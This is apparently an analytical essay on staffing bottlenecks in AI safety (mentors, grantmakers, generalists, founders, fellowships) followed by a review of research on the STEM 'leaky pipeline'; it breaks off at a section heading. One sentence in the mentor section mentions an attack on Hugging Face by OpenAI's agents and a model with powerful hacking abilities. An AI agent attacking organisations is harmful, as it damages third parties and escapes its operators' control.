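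A different team at the same funder has published more of its arithmetic. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, mostly in global health and other areas outside AI safety. The team received 474 applications and awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organisations. The most common grants went to career-advising programmes linked to effective altruism and to fellowships, in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. The team judged these by

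career transitions ÷ cost

and compared the result with its minimum standard for a grant. It estimates that, across most of the recommended grants, a dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit. Applied to the whole $13.1 million, that would be roughly $72 billion. The team stresses that the estimates are early and uncertain. A figure this large must depend mostly on the value it assigns to each transition, and an error there would matter more than any plausible error in counting them. The count is uncertain too, since the team found that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways.

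The team had also expected to spend about $5 million and had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at only 25%. It received more than 400, and many of the best came from organisations outside the effective altruism network, several of which it hadn't heard of. These staff knew the area well but still badly underestimated how many organisations in it were worth funding, which is a reason to be cautious when any funder claims to know where the bottleneck is.

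### Several shortages at once

The reasoning is simplest if there is only one bottleneck, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes shortages in almost every kind of work except junior research. The evidence for these shortages varies a lot.

| Kind of work | Who seems to be scarce | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | Senior researchers who can mentor others, and research managers | Interviews with employers |
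| Information security | Security specialists | A 2023 survey and an analysis of job advertisements |
| Policy | Experienced political operators, and people with both technical and policy knowledge | Unpublished data, because the fullest public account dates from 2023 |
| Grantmaking | Grantmakers in general | Statements by current and former grantmakers |
| Leadership and founding | Possibly leaders and founders | Anecdotes |

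Nearly half the jobs at AI companies advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills. This is good evidence of demand, but whether there is a shortage also depends on how many people apply. Żurek says she found no solid data on leaders and founders, although her intuition is that the field needs more of them.

Most of this evidence comes from a few organisations. Żurek warns that she relied on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers for the section on grantmaking and on MATS and Ryan Kidd for much of the rest. She had been around AI safety for only four months. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, Kairos and 80,000 Hours, so when several of them report the same shortage, they may be repeating each other. For example, *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) bases its claim that research management is a substantial bottleneck on one person's account, which 80,000 Hours says matches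 what it hears from other leaders.

These organisations are still well placed to know which of their own posts are empty. They could help by publishing how long each vacancy stayed open, how many qualified people applied and what it paid. Pay matters because training may be the wrong remedy. Żurek thinks the field rewards researchers more than the people who lead organisations, whereas most companies and political parties do the opposite. 80,000 Hours says people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves rather than manage it, even though a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. If capable people are turning down leadership and management jobs, employers might fill them sooner by paying more.

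A bottleneck can also move while funders are responding to it. Kairos reports that since it made its argument in April, other programmes have started training generalists and many people have moved out of research. Funders who act on the same diagnosis at once could easily overshoot, particularly if each plans without accounting for the others.

### Mentors and the queue

The shortage of senior researchers is the best-explained bottleneck. John Teichman, who interviewed employers for MATS, explains that a senior researcher can supervise only so many people before quality suffers, so an organisation may have money for more staff but nobody to train them. It then looks for people who need little supervision, but a CV, an interview or even a publication doesn't reliably identify them. Employers therefore rely on having worked with someone, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they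 trust.

This makes it hard for a capable newcomer to get a first job, because they need a job to get the evidence employers want. Fellowships help by giving mentors a few months to observe each fellow. Some of the people Teichman interviewed thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would hurt the research.

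Mentors weren't the limit everywhere. A few larger organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them hiring. Teichman describes his findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study. He did fewer interviews about governance, so the explanation is more reliable for technical research.

When supervision is the bottleneck, attracting more beginners mostly lengthens the queue, as it does when the number of jobs is fixed. The queue is already growing without much help from funders. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says that many applicants mentioned recent events such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, or the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. SPAR has well over 500 places, so it will turn away around nine in ten applicants if each application came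 from a different person.

Experienced people are also waiting to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were making serious efforts to join after at least a year of public appeals for more people. Funding more publicity now would add to a group that the field is struggling to absorb.

### Would more juniors help anyway?

One of three good replies is that today's juniors will later become mentors. Teichman himself thinks programmes should aim to produce people who can work independently and eventually supervise others.

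Juniors who become mentors can ease a shortage of mentors, but how much this helps depends on how long it takes. Suppose the field has 100 mentors, each of whom supervises three juniors at a time, and each junior needs two years of supervision. The field can then take 150 new juniors a year. If 40% of them become mentors after five years, the first year's intake adds 60 mentors, which raises the limit to 240 juniors a year. Until then the limit stays at 150, however many people apply. If programmes chose or trained juniors so that 60% became mentors, the first intake would add 90. On these invented numbers, the case for spending on juniors who already have mentors is stronger than the case for attracting new applicants.

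Another reply is that newcomers create jobs by founding organisations. There seems to be plenty for them to do. Coefficient Giving receives no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to support, according to its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. But a new organisation needs experienced staff. If a senior researcher leaves to found one, the three juniors they were supervising need another mentor, so the shortage may get worse at first. Żurek also notes that incubators and funders look for credibility, which people mostly gain through research, so potential founders who aren't researchers may never get their support. She guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year and that perhaps only a few of those have much impact.

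The last reply is that a larger pool lets employers hire better people, even if they don't hire more of them. 80,000 Hours argues that the best people are considerably more productive than their peers, and that the best candidate for a job is often significantly better than the second best. This is probably the strongest case for a wide entrance, but it depends on how well employers can recognise ability.

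Suppose ability follows a normal distribution among applicants, and an employer hires the person with the highest assessment score. If r is the correlation between the score and true ability, and m is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, then

expected ability of the person hired = r × m

measured in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Correlation between score and ability | 100 applicants | 200 applicants |
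| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 1 (perfect assessment) | 2.51 | 2.75 |

When the correlation between assessments and job performance is 0.5, doubling the pool of candidates improves the hire by 0.12 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to 0.6 improves the hire by 0.25 without attracting anyone new. Żurek says that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, so there is room to improve them. Teichman suggests an inexpensive improvement, which is for mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of every fellow that employers would trust more than an ordinary academic reference. It would cover qualities such as independence and research taste (a sense of which projects are worth doing).

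The normal distribution may understate the benefit. If ability is distributed with a long tail, as large fortunes are, doubling the pool could raise the expected output of the best applicant by about 40%. However, the calculation assumes that the second hundred applicants are as good as the first. At SPAR, the number of strong applications has risen more slowly than the total, so the gain is likely to be smaller than the increase in applications suggests.

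### Money that waits for staff

Funders face a shortage of grantmakers, similar to the shortage of mentors. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expects the field's few dozen grantmakers to soon direct more than $1 billion a year. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it expected to grant about $1 billion for AI work that year from its main donor alone. It claimed that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million, and that without them the money would usually go ungranted for another year.

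On those figures, 10 to 33 new grantmakers could direct an extra $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the field will need dozens. Even this many may be hard to find. Coefficient Giving says it often hires fewer people than it planned to, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few had applied.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, was sceptical. The fund's temporary grantmakers spend a month or two investigating, then give millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop doing it if it doesn't. He named five organisations, including MATS and Apollo Research, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million.

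Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation might still lack money because it is waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at its case, because it wants other donors, or because its extra projects are useful but fall below the funder's standard. Only the first reason is a shortage of staff. When the standard is the obstacle, the funder has decided to wait rather than spend, and hiring another grantmaker wouldn't necessarily change that.

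The more convincing part of the reply was that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker identifies a gap, plans a project and finds someone to run it. This takes much more time per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient Giving had already made room for it by closing its call for AI governance proposals in January, as its *Request for Proposals* explains. In a footnote to the May post, Coefficient Giving says that founders are scarce too, but that grantmakers can find more by searching longer.

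Coefficient Giving can hire recent graduates for some of these jobs, and says several did very well within 18 months. But it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. The research organisations that hire from the talent pipeline, much of which Coefficient Giving funds, have the same problem.

This may also make large grants to existing programmes more attractive. The Kairos grant was almost four times the total that the careers team awarded after reviewing 474 applications. The two teams have different aims, and the Kairos grant may have taken months of work, but one large grant usually takes less staff time per dollar than many small ones. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger*, which covers the team that funds effective giving and careers, accepts that extra dollars may achieve less at mature organisations but says that even these "haven't hit a ceiling". Even if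 their programmes can still grow, employers may be unable to hire the additional graduates.

### When AI systems do junior work

Employers' needs may be changing faster than programmes can train people to meet them. In 2024, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* reported strong demand from AI companies for experienced "iterators", who run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. In late 2025, Teichman still found a strong preference for iterators. But most of the technical organisations he spoke to expected people who invent new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more everyday experiments. They also expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

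Part of the reason is that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools. They notice when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the system what to fix, whereas juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a similar change there. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying that the company is hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The headline claims more than the quotation supports. Anthropic also hired more than 40% of its first class of fellows, so it hasn't stopped taking people from training programmes.

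The interviewees' predictions could be wrong. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said that MATS hadn't formally checked, though his impression was that its categories were still sound. AI tools might also ease the mentor shortage by answering some of the questions that juniors now take to their supervisors. But people usually develop judgement through several years of junior work. If employers stop paying for that work, they may save mentors' time but eventually have fewer experienced researchers.

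The value of training people who will contribute years from now depends on how soon AI transforms research. Coefficient Giving's May post says many employees at leading AI companies increasingly expect full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a student who starts now will not become a mentor in time, and the case for funding students depends on what they can do within months. Such a short timeline favours experienced people. Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the judgement that senior roles require takes years or even decades to develop.

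A funder can plan around more than one forecast. Suppose it thinks extra staff will be useful for either three more years or ten, with equal probability. A student who needs five years to become a mentor would provide no mentoring if the period is three years and five years of it if the period is ten, or 2.5 years on average. A manager who needs two months to learn the field would provide about 6.3 years of management on average. On this measure, the funder should be willing to pay about two and a half times as much to recruit the manager, although the student might do useful research before becoming a mentor. Coefficient Giving is currently paying for both approaches, since its careers team set out to focus on mid-career and senior professionals while Kairos is expanding its work with students.

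## Whether the pipeline produces the wrong mix of people

A fellowship could place all its graduates and still leave employers short of staff if it trained nearly all of them for the same kind of work. In August 2025, Chris Clay, who compiled the LinkedIn data on fellowship alumni, argued that AI safety had roughly this problem. He had completed Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, and expected the next step to be fairly easy, but he spent six months applying to fellowships without success. He later spent about 30 hours studying how the field trains people.

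### Clay's argument

Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, but only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

Getting into a research fellowship takes unusual research ability and usually a desire for a research career. Those who get in are more motivated to stay in the field, so they make up much of the pool from which organisations later choose managers, advocates and policy staff. Many people in those jobs therefore rely on what Clay calls their secondary skillset. He thinks someone at the 94th percentile for research, who would just miss a fellowship, could easily be at the 99th for government work or advocacy.

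Fellowships also affect what people try to do. Thousands apply for them each year, but Clay thinks very few write to organisations offering other kinds of help. Because employers treat a fellowship as proof of commitment, researchers can show theirs more easily than other people can.

How much this harms the field depends on how strongly research and management ability correlate, and on how carefully employers choose managers. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a fellowship, it takes the 100 best researchers, and ten of them later become managers. The table shows the average management ability of those ten, in standard deviations above the average applicant, assuming that both abilities are normally distributed and that the fellowship and employers can measure them perfectly.

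| Correlation between the two abilities | Ten fellows at random | Ten best managers among the fellows | Ten best managers among all 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Promoting fellows without much thought gives poor results, as Clay fears. Choosing carefully among them recovers most of the loss if the two abilities are even moderately related. But the table leaves out good managers who never applied because they had no interest in research, and their absence may be the larger loss.

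### The survey of 25 leaders

Clay's main published evidence about what the field needs is a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) asked people at a meeting of the movement's community-building organisations to rate how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. On a seven-point scale, leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0. Management, policy expertise and media skills also scored high, while many technical skills scored lower.

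But the question was about skills "across the EA movement", which also works on global health and farm animal welfare. The same respondents thought only about 27% of the movement's resources should go to AI. A charity that distributes malaria nets has little use for an interpretability researcher, so technical skills could score low even if AI safety organisations badly needed them. The organisers had also invited some people because they worked in communications or fundraising, which may have raised the score for media skills.

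The survey only weakly supports Clay's claim about AI safety, because respondents rated how valuable each skill was, not how hard it was to find, and the skills question didn't cover whether fellowships were training the right people. Most of the people Clay spoke to agreed with him, which is more relevant evidence, but many of the people he thanks are field-builders.

One commenter disputed Clay's summary that the top seven skills were all about management or communications, arguing that leadership and policy expertise are neither. The commenter said that programmes already put a lot of effort into training people for policy, but that there is no such pipeline for leadership, mostly because nobody knows how to build a good one. If that's right, a new leadership fellowship might not produce leaders.

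### A former fellow or an experienced manager

Clay illustrates the problem with two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A did MATS, became an AI safety researcher and rose to research manager. Applicant B has an MBA and managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety in mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would consider A more committed, although MATS was simply part of A's career and B may have pledged a tenth of their income to charity or started an AI safety group.

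A commenter who has done a lot of hiring would also choose A if he had to decide on this information alone, but for a different reason. He had trained other people to be adequate managers and could do the same with A, but he couldn't train B to understand the technical work well enough to set priorities. Commitment mattered much less to him, and he could think of four people he had hired who looked less committed to effective altruism than either applicant. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, having once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, all of whom dropped out.

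This is a good reason to prefer A for running a research team, and it fits what employers have said they want. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* reported that organisations with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to people who run experiments and to "amplifiers", who have enough technical skill to do research but whose main strengths are communication and management. But the reason doesn't apply to a head of finance or the director of a public campaign, who don't decide which experiments to run, and Clay doesn't specify what the manager's team does in the example.

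Employers disagree even about research managers. In the interviews for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, one participant said that a strong project manager would struggle without some background in research, while another thought seniority mattered more. A third described the opposite mistake, in which people without a background in operations ran operations as if it were research, and the organisation had to correct their work and give them more training.

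The hiring commenter also conceded part of Clay's argument. He knows what doing well at MATS looks like, but he thinks his team could easily have passed over two or three of those four hires if the person reading their CVs hadn't understood what made them stand out. A fellowship can therefore give someone an advantage just because employers recognise it.

### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

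In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026), Topaz, agucova and Bates, staff at Kairos and Constellation, use a similar count to make the case for generalists. They compare the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to complete research fellowships that year with around 300 in seven programmes for everyone else, including journalists, founders and policy staff. They estimate that the routes into field-building lead to only about five to ten hires a year.

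The comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance. The research total includes part-time programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and is partly extrapolated from data that ends in late 2024. Topaz and colleagues also say that the field now has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people doing non-research work. On those figures, the programmes train generalists in roughly the proportion that the field already employs them, which is a problem only if the field now needs a different mix.

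Their best evidence that the pipeline produces the wrong mix of people is anecdotal and about hiring. They report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer qualify. To qualify, someone must be competent, strongly committed to the mission and knowledgeable about AI safety.

Requiring all three of these quickly shrinks the pool. Suppose 500 people apply, one in five meets each requirement, and meeting one requirement doesn't make someone more likely to meet another. Only four people would meet all three (500 × 0.2³). If the employer were willing to teach new staff about AI safety, 20 would qualify. Part of the shortage may therefore come from how much employers expect people to know before they start.

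Topaz and colleagues defend the requirement for "soft ops" jobs such as managing programmes. They think that someone without the background would miss opportunities an insider would notice, and that the vacancies they have in mind need more than a BlueDot course. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* also calls it fair to expect managers to learn the basics before applying. But if experienced professionals can learn enough within weeks, as several employers think, it makes little sense to leave a post empty for months to find someone who already knows the field.

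The evidence on applicants is mixed. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone whose background was a less obvious match did very well. If CVs are this unreliable, employers could be rejecting good applicants and advancing weaker ones.

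Some employers may also be looking for the wrong things. Five interviewees involved in hiring described questions about values, such as which events someone had attended, that mostly tested familiarity with the community. Someone who had spent 15 years in government could easily fail such a question while caring just as much about AI risk.

*80,000 Hours says we need more people* notes that an employer with 300 good applicants can be picky, but this doesn't explain why posts stay empty. For a post to stay empty, the employer must prefer hiring nobody to hiring the best person available.

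Moss and Sleegers' survey gives some idea of when that would be reasonable. On average, the leaders valued filling a junior post at about $272,000 and a senior one at $1.45 million. Hiring their second choice instead of their first would lose them about $89,000 of that value for the junior post and $455,000 for the senior one, so a second-choice senior hire is still worth almost $1 million more than a vacancy. For junior posts, the median value of the second choice was only $95,000, which may be no more than the person costs to employ.

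These numbers are very rough, since respondents found the questions difficult and their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. But the numbers suggest that waiting for a better candidate is easier to justify for junior posts than for senior ones. An employer who leaves a senior post empty must think that the remaining applicants are much worse than a normal second choice, or that a bad hire could do serious damage.

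An employer could test some of this with little effort by giving its usual work test to a random sample of the applicants it rejects for not knowing the field, and having someone mark the answers without seeing the CVs. If several applicants did well, the employer would know that its screening was contributing to the shortage.

### Kidd on founders

Ryan Kidd of MATS makes a related complaint in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He thinks the field gives researchers more status, better pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders, so people who could start organisations do research instead. He also suspects that the people most worried about AI tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, which makes them poorly suited to founding organisations. He acknowledges that he runs such an organisation himself and that he has less evidence than he would like.

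According to Kidd, applications from prospective MATS fellows are growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from mentors by 2.2, but the number of working researchers is growing by only 1.25. At that rate, the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times as large by then, which would require growth by a factor of 1.33 to 1.78 a year.

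Kidd concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraint. The figures show interest growing faster than employment, but a shortage of money or of senior researchers to supervise newcomers would produce the same pattern.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who mentors MATS fellows, replied that founding an AI safety organisation is very hard and that he generally recommends it only after some experience in the field. He argued that founders must make difficult judgements with nobody to defer to, and often don't find out when they are wrong. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Many of the successful founders Kidd lists have research-heavy roles. Kidd takes this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige, but we would also expect it if Nanda is right that founders need experience.

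They disagree less than it first appears. Kidd said he wasn't mainly addressing junior people, and he agrees that strong researchers should found research organisations. He thinks other kinds of organisation, such as training programmes and advocacy groups, don't need founders with research skills. But the founders he gives as examples already had relevant experience, from running student groups or working at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

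A more worrying objection is that new organisations may do harm. A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the field can't rely on market forces to correct it, so founders need their own understanding of what would reduce the risk. The commenter expected that encouraging young people to start organisations would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to AI developers, and guessed that this would make matters worse. Kidd knew of only two such companies to have come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted it.

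The same discussion raised the possibility that selection is also narrowing the range of *researchers*. The Lightcone commenter claimed that half of recent MATS fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was wrong in his experience. He agreed, however, that mentors increasingly look for people who can carry out research well, particularly in machine learning, and he considers this a good thing.

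Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered more very impressive people in the fourth, and also more very incompetent ones. This is only one person's impression, but a selection process that gets better at measuring a few skills could easily reject weak applicants along with some strong ones whose abilities it doesn't measure.

### The Generator Residency and other new routes

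Topaz and colleagues announced the Generator Residency in the same post where they argued for generalists. Residents first meet people in the field and pitch projects, then spend most of the three-month residency carrying one out. The organisers hope that most residents who are looking for work will have full-time jobs at impactful organisations within a year of finishing.

The first cohort ran from June to August 2026. Two of the 27 residents described in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* acted as chiefs of staff, one to the founder of a new organisation and the other to a team leader at Constellation. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field about their difficulties, then designed a training course for managers. Bryan Sukidi worked on Kairos's shared database of candidates.

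Judging by the descriptions, well over half of the residents worked on recruiting people, training them or matching them with jobs. One project invited 40 of the world's best debaters to spend a weekend learning about AI safety. This could bring in valuable people from outside research, but it also adds to the number of people who need jobs. The residents who joined an organisation or trained its managers more directly addressed the shortage the residency was meant to relieve.

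The residency has no placement results yet, and the organisers' deadline is August 2027. Kairos's count of about 80 placements covers all its programmes, so it doesn't show how the residency did. The organisers' target excludes residents who weren't looking for work, so the number of those residents will matter when results arrive.

MATS is running a founding and field-building track for the first time in autumn 2026, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. The cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December, so it has no results yet either. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says the track wants people who will launch something new. One group of mentors will accept impressive experience outside AI safety, such as five years at a leading consultancy, in place of a record in the field. This is close to what Clay wanted for Applicant B, although applicants to that group must also show strong motivation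 to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

Astra, Constellation's fellowship, already had a few places for field-builders and has now accepted some founders and people considering becoming founders. In London, Gen Stream looks for competence, judgement and thoughtfulness about AI risk more than credentials, but warns that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply. Clay's count of three is now out of date, though most of the new routes are small.

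### More channels, or a different model

Clay's argument and the case for generalists don't show that pipeline models are wrong. Topaz and colleagues found the imbalance by comparing the people in training with the jobs that need filling, which is what a pipeline model is for. A funnel that ends in a single count of people working in AI safety would not have revealed the imbalance, because the count rises by one whether the field gains another junior researcher or a badly needed operations director. Field-builders can fix the imbalance by counting each kind of job separately and opening new routes where there are too few candidates.

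New programmes answer Clay's point about credentials less fully. If employers start to look for the Generator Residency on a generalist's CV, as they look for MATS on a researcher's, a programme with 27 places could become another credential that few people can get. Applicant B might then have to leave a job and spend three months in Berkeley to seem as committed as someone who had done the residency. The programmes for non-researchers that Clay counted were already at least as hard to get into as the research fellowships.

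The model itself would be the problem if good managers and founders mostly learn by doing the work elsewhere and gain little from a series of AI safety programmes. Nobody seems to have compared generalists who came through such programmes with people hired directly from other sectors. Once the first graduates of the new programmes have been in their jobs for a year, employers could rate both groups on the same criteria. If the direct hires did just as well, employers could fill more posts by changing how they hire than by waiting for another residency to train people.

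## The leaky pipeline in science and engineering

Researchers have compared people who entered science and engineering by the expected route with people who arrived another way. Critics of the pipeline model in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) have decades of survey data on who enters, who leaves, and who arrives late.

### A shortage that never came

According to BlueSci (2021), a student science magazine, the idea of a STEM pipeline entered education policy in the 1970s, when Western countries worried about having enough scientists to keep up with rival powers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds research, used the idea for planning. The NSF's *The Pipeline for Scientific and Technical Personnel*, from the late 1980s, follows one age group from the second year of high school and covers the natural sciences, mathematics, computing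 and engineering.

| Stage | People | Share of the age group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the second year of high school, 1977 | 4,000,000 | 100% |
| Interested in a science or engineering career | 730,000 | 18% |
| Still interested in the last year of high school | 590,000 | 15% |
| Intended to major in these subjects on entering college | 340,000 | 8.5% |
| Bachelor's degree | 206,000 | 5% |
| Graduate study | 61,000 | 1.5% |
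| Doctorate (expected) | 10,000 | 0.25% |

Many of the 206,000 graduates had not been among the 340,000 first-year students. Of the 250,000 who started at four-year colleges intending to study science or engineering, only 110,000 were majoring in those subjects two years later. Another 55,000 students had switched in from other subjects, and 55,000 more had transferred from two-year colleges or returned after dropping out, so half of the third-year majors were newcomers or returners. Some of the returners may have wanted to study science all along, but the NSF didn't know how many.

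The NSF described switching between majors as "virtually offsetting flows" and defended the pipeline as a useful simplification for planners. Excluding the new field of computer science, between 3.7% and 4.3% of 22-year-olds had earned a bachelor's degree in these subjects each year for about 30 years. If the total is that steady, a planner doesn't need to know which students it comes from.

The NSF used the steady share to predict how many scientists and engineers the country would have. The number of 22-year-olds was going to fall until 1996, so the NSF expected fewer graduates and broad shortages. Its analysts eventually predicted a shortfall of about 675,000 scientists and engineers over two decades. Mervis (1991) reported in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that by October 1991 a congressional committee was investigating whether politics had influenced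 that number. After hearings the next year, members of the committee concluded that the NSF had deliberately ignored valid criticism of the model.

The shortage never came, partly because many more international students arrived after changes to immigration law. The share of young people taking these degrees also rose. Even excluding computer science, American colleges awarded about 180,000 STEM bachelor's degrees in 2001 and 356,000 in 2024, while the number of young adults grew much more slowly.

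The NSF had seen earlier shortages disappear without much government action, because students changed majors, graduates changed occupations, and employers relaxed their requirements and trained people on the job. It thought these adjustments would work less well with fewer young people. That worry was reasonable, but it couldn't be tested using a model with fixed rates.

### Women, minorities and the leak

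In *Who Will Do Science?*, a report for the Rockefeller Foundation, Berryman (1983) studied why women and some minorities held so few advanced degrees in science and mathematics. She distinguished between two possible reasons, that people might leave education before earning an advanced degree or that they might earn one in another subject. She also examined when the pool of future scientists first forms and how it changes as students get older.

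Other writers simplified this to a picture in which women drain away at every stage. A 1993 article in *Science* was titled "The pipeline is leaking women all the way along". In this debate, a leak usually means that women leave at a higher rate than men. Most people with a physics degree, whatever their sex, never take a doctorate, and that alone isn't generally seen as a problem.

If w and m are the conversion rates for women and men at each stage, then

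women per man at the end = women per man at the start × (w₁ ÷ m₁) × (w₂ ÷ m₂) × …

If women and men drop out at the same rate during a stage, the proportion of women stays the same, however many people leave. A field can also have few women even if none drop out, because few started.

The leaky pipeline metaphor contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that most scientists come through a fixed sequence that begins at school. The second is that women and minorities leave it at higher rates than everyone else.

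### Scientists who weren't in the pipeline

Cannady, Greenwald and Harris (2014), in *Problematizing the STEM Pipeline Metaphor*, tested the pipeline's fixed sequence using the National Educational Longitudinal Study of 1988, a survey that followed American students from eighth grade, when they were about 14. The pipeline didn't describe the route of nearly half of those who became scientists or engineers. Of people with STEM bachelor's degrees, 39% hadn't intended to enter STEM when asked in eighth or twelfth grade.

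A blog from the University of North Texas Libraries gives a higher figure. It reports that 430 people in the survey went into STEM careers, and that 72.7% of them had neither taken calculus in high school nor expressed an early interest in STEM. Those are the usual signs of being in the pipeline, so if the figure is right, the pipeline model failed to describe far more than half of them, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly half". Perhaps the blog misdescribes the group, or perhaps Cannady and colleagues used a looser test for their main result.

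The rule for who counts as following the pipeline matters more than the size of the sample. With 430 people, chance would typically move a figure near 50% by at most about five percentage points either way. But someone who took calculus because their school expected it, then chose engineering at 18, could count as following the pipeline or not, depending on whether the rule requires mathematics, interest or both.

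The pipeline model also fits some subjects better than others, which a single pipeline for all of STEM hides. According to the same blog, people who went into computing or the life sciences were twice as likely to lack both the mathematics and the early interest as those who went into physical science, mathematics or engineering.

Cannady and colleagues prefer to describe pathways instead of a pipeline. They group STEM graduates and people who enter STEM careers into four composite trajectories, each representing many individual routes.

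Their result is good evidence that early preparation isn't necessary for a STEM career, but it doesn't show that preparation makes little difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are well prepared and keen on science, and 30 of them become scientists, as do 30 of the other 900. Half of the scientists would then come from outside the pipeline, but a prepared student would be nine times as likely to become one (30% against 3.3%).

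### More arrivals than departures

Students still change their minds about what to study once they are at college. Science in the Classroom's *Studies suggest a two-way street for science majors* describes research at Indiana University, where 24% of students who arrived planning a STEM degree had moved to another field by the end of their first year, while 27% of those who hadn't planned one had moved into STEM.

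Hal Salzman of Rutgers University, who has long questioned claims of a shortage of STEM workers, looked for the same pattern nationally. In *Reconceptualizing STEM college pathways*, Salzman, Douglas and Khudododov (2025) used federal surveys of two groups of students, who entered four-year colleges in 2004 and 2012 (Heldrich Center, *New Research Finds College STEM Pathways Are a Two-Way Street*, 2026). In both groups, about a third of those who started in STEM graduated in another field, but more students finished with STEM degrees than had started in STEM.

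The Heldrich Center, where Salzman is a fellow, adds that nearly one in five STEM graduates began in another subject or without having chosen a major. These numbers can't all be right. If 100 people start and a third leave, 67 remain. If those 67 are four fifths of the graduates, there are only 84 graduates, fewer than the 100 who started.

The counts for the students who entered in 2004 make more sense.

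| Students | Number | Share of STEM graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started in STEM | 219,750 | |
| Started in STEM but graduated in another subject | 67,243 | |
| Started and graduated in STEM | 152,507 | 64% |
| Switched to STEM from another declared major | 31,643 | 13% |
| Started undeclared and graduated in STEM | 53,418 | 22% |
| All STEM graduates | 237,568 | 100% |

Late entrants were therefore 36% of this group's STEM graduates. The published abstract of *Reconceptualizing college STEM pathways* (2026) applies the figure of just under 20% to graduates who "first began as non-STEM majors". That is closer to the 13% who switched from another declared subject, but still doesn't match. That share may have been higher among the students who entered in 2012. Either way, the figure of just under 20% can't include everyone who started undeclared.

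The undeclared students are also the weakest part of the argument. Some colleges don't let first-year students declare a major, so a student who had wanted to be a chemist since childhood could be counted as someone whom college attracted to science. The researchers tried two corrections. The first moved about 9,400 undeclared students into the starting group, which cut the growth from 8.1% to about 4%. The second used a separate survey of students' intentions and moved about 18,500, which turned the growth into a 0.3% fall.

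It is safer to say that arrivals roughly replaced departures than that they exceeded them. Even with the larger correction, about 72,000 of the STEM graduates, or 30%, were late entrants, which is far too many for a model in which people only leave.

A bigger limitation is that the study includes only people who completed a bachelor's degree within six years. A student who started in engineering and dropped out of college isn't in the starting group, so their departure isn't counted. The NSF's older figures suggest this omission matters. By the third year, about as many students had switched into science as out of it, but about 25,000 more science students had left four-year colleges than had entered or returned to them. The "two-way street" describes well how graduates chose their subjects, but it doesn't show that colleges rarely lose science students.

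### Whether women still leave faster

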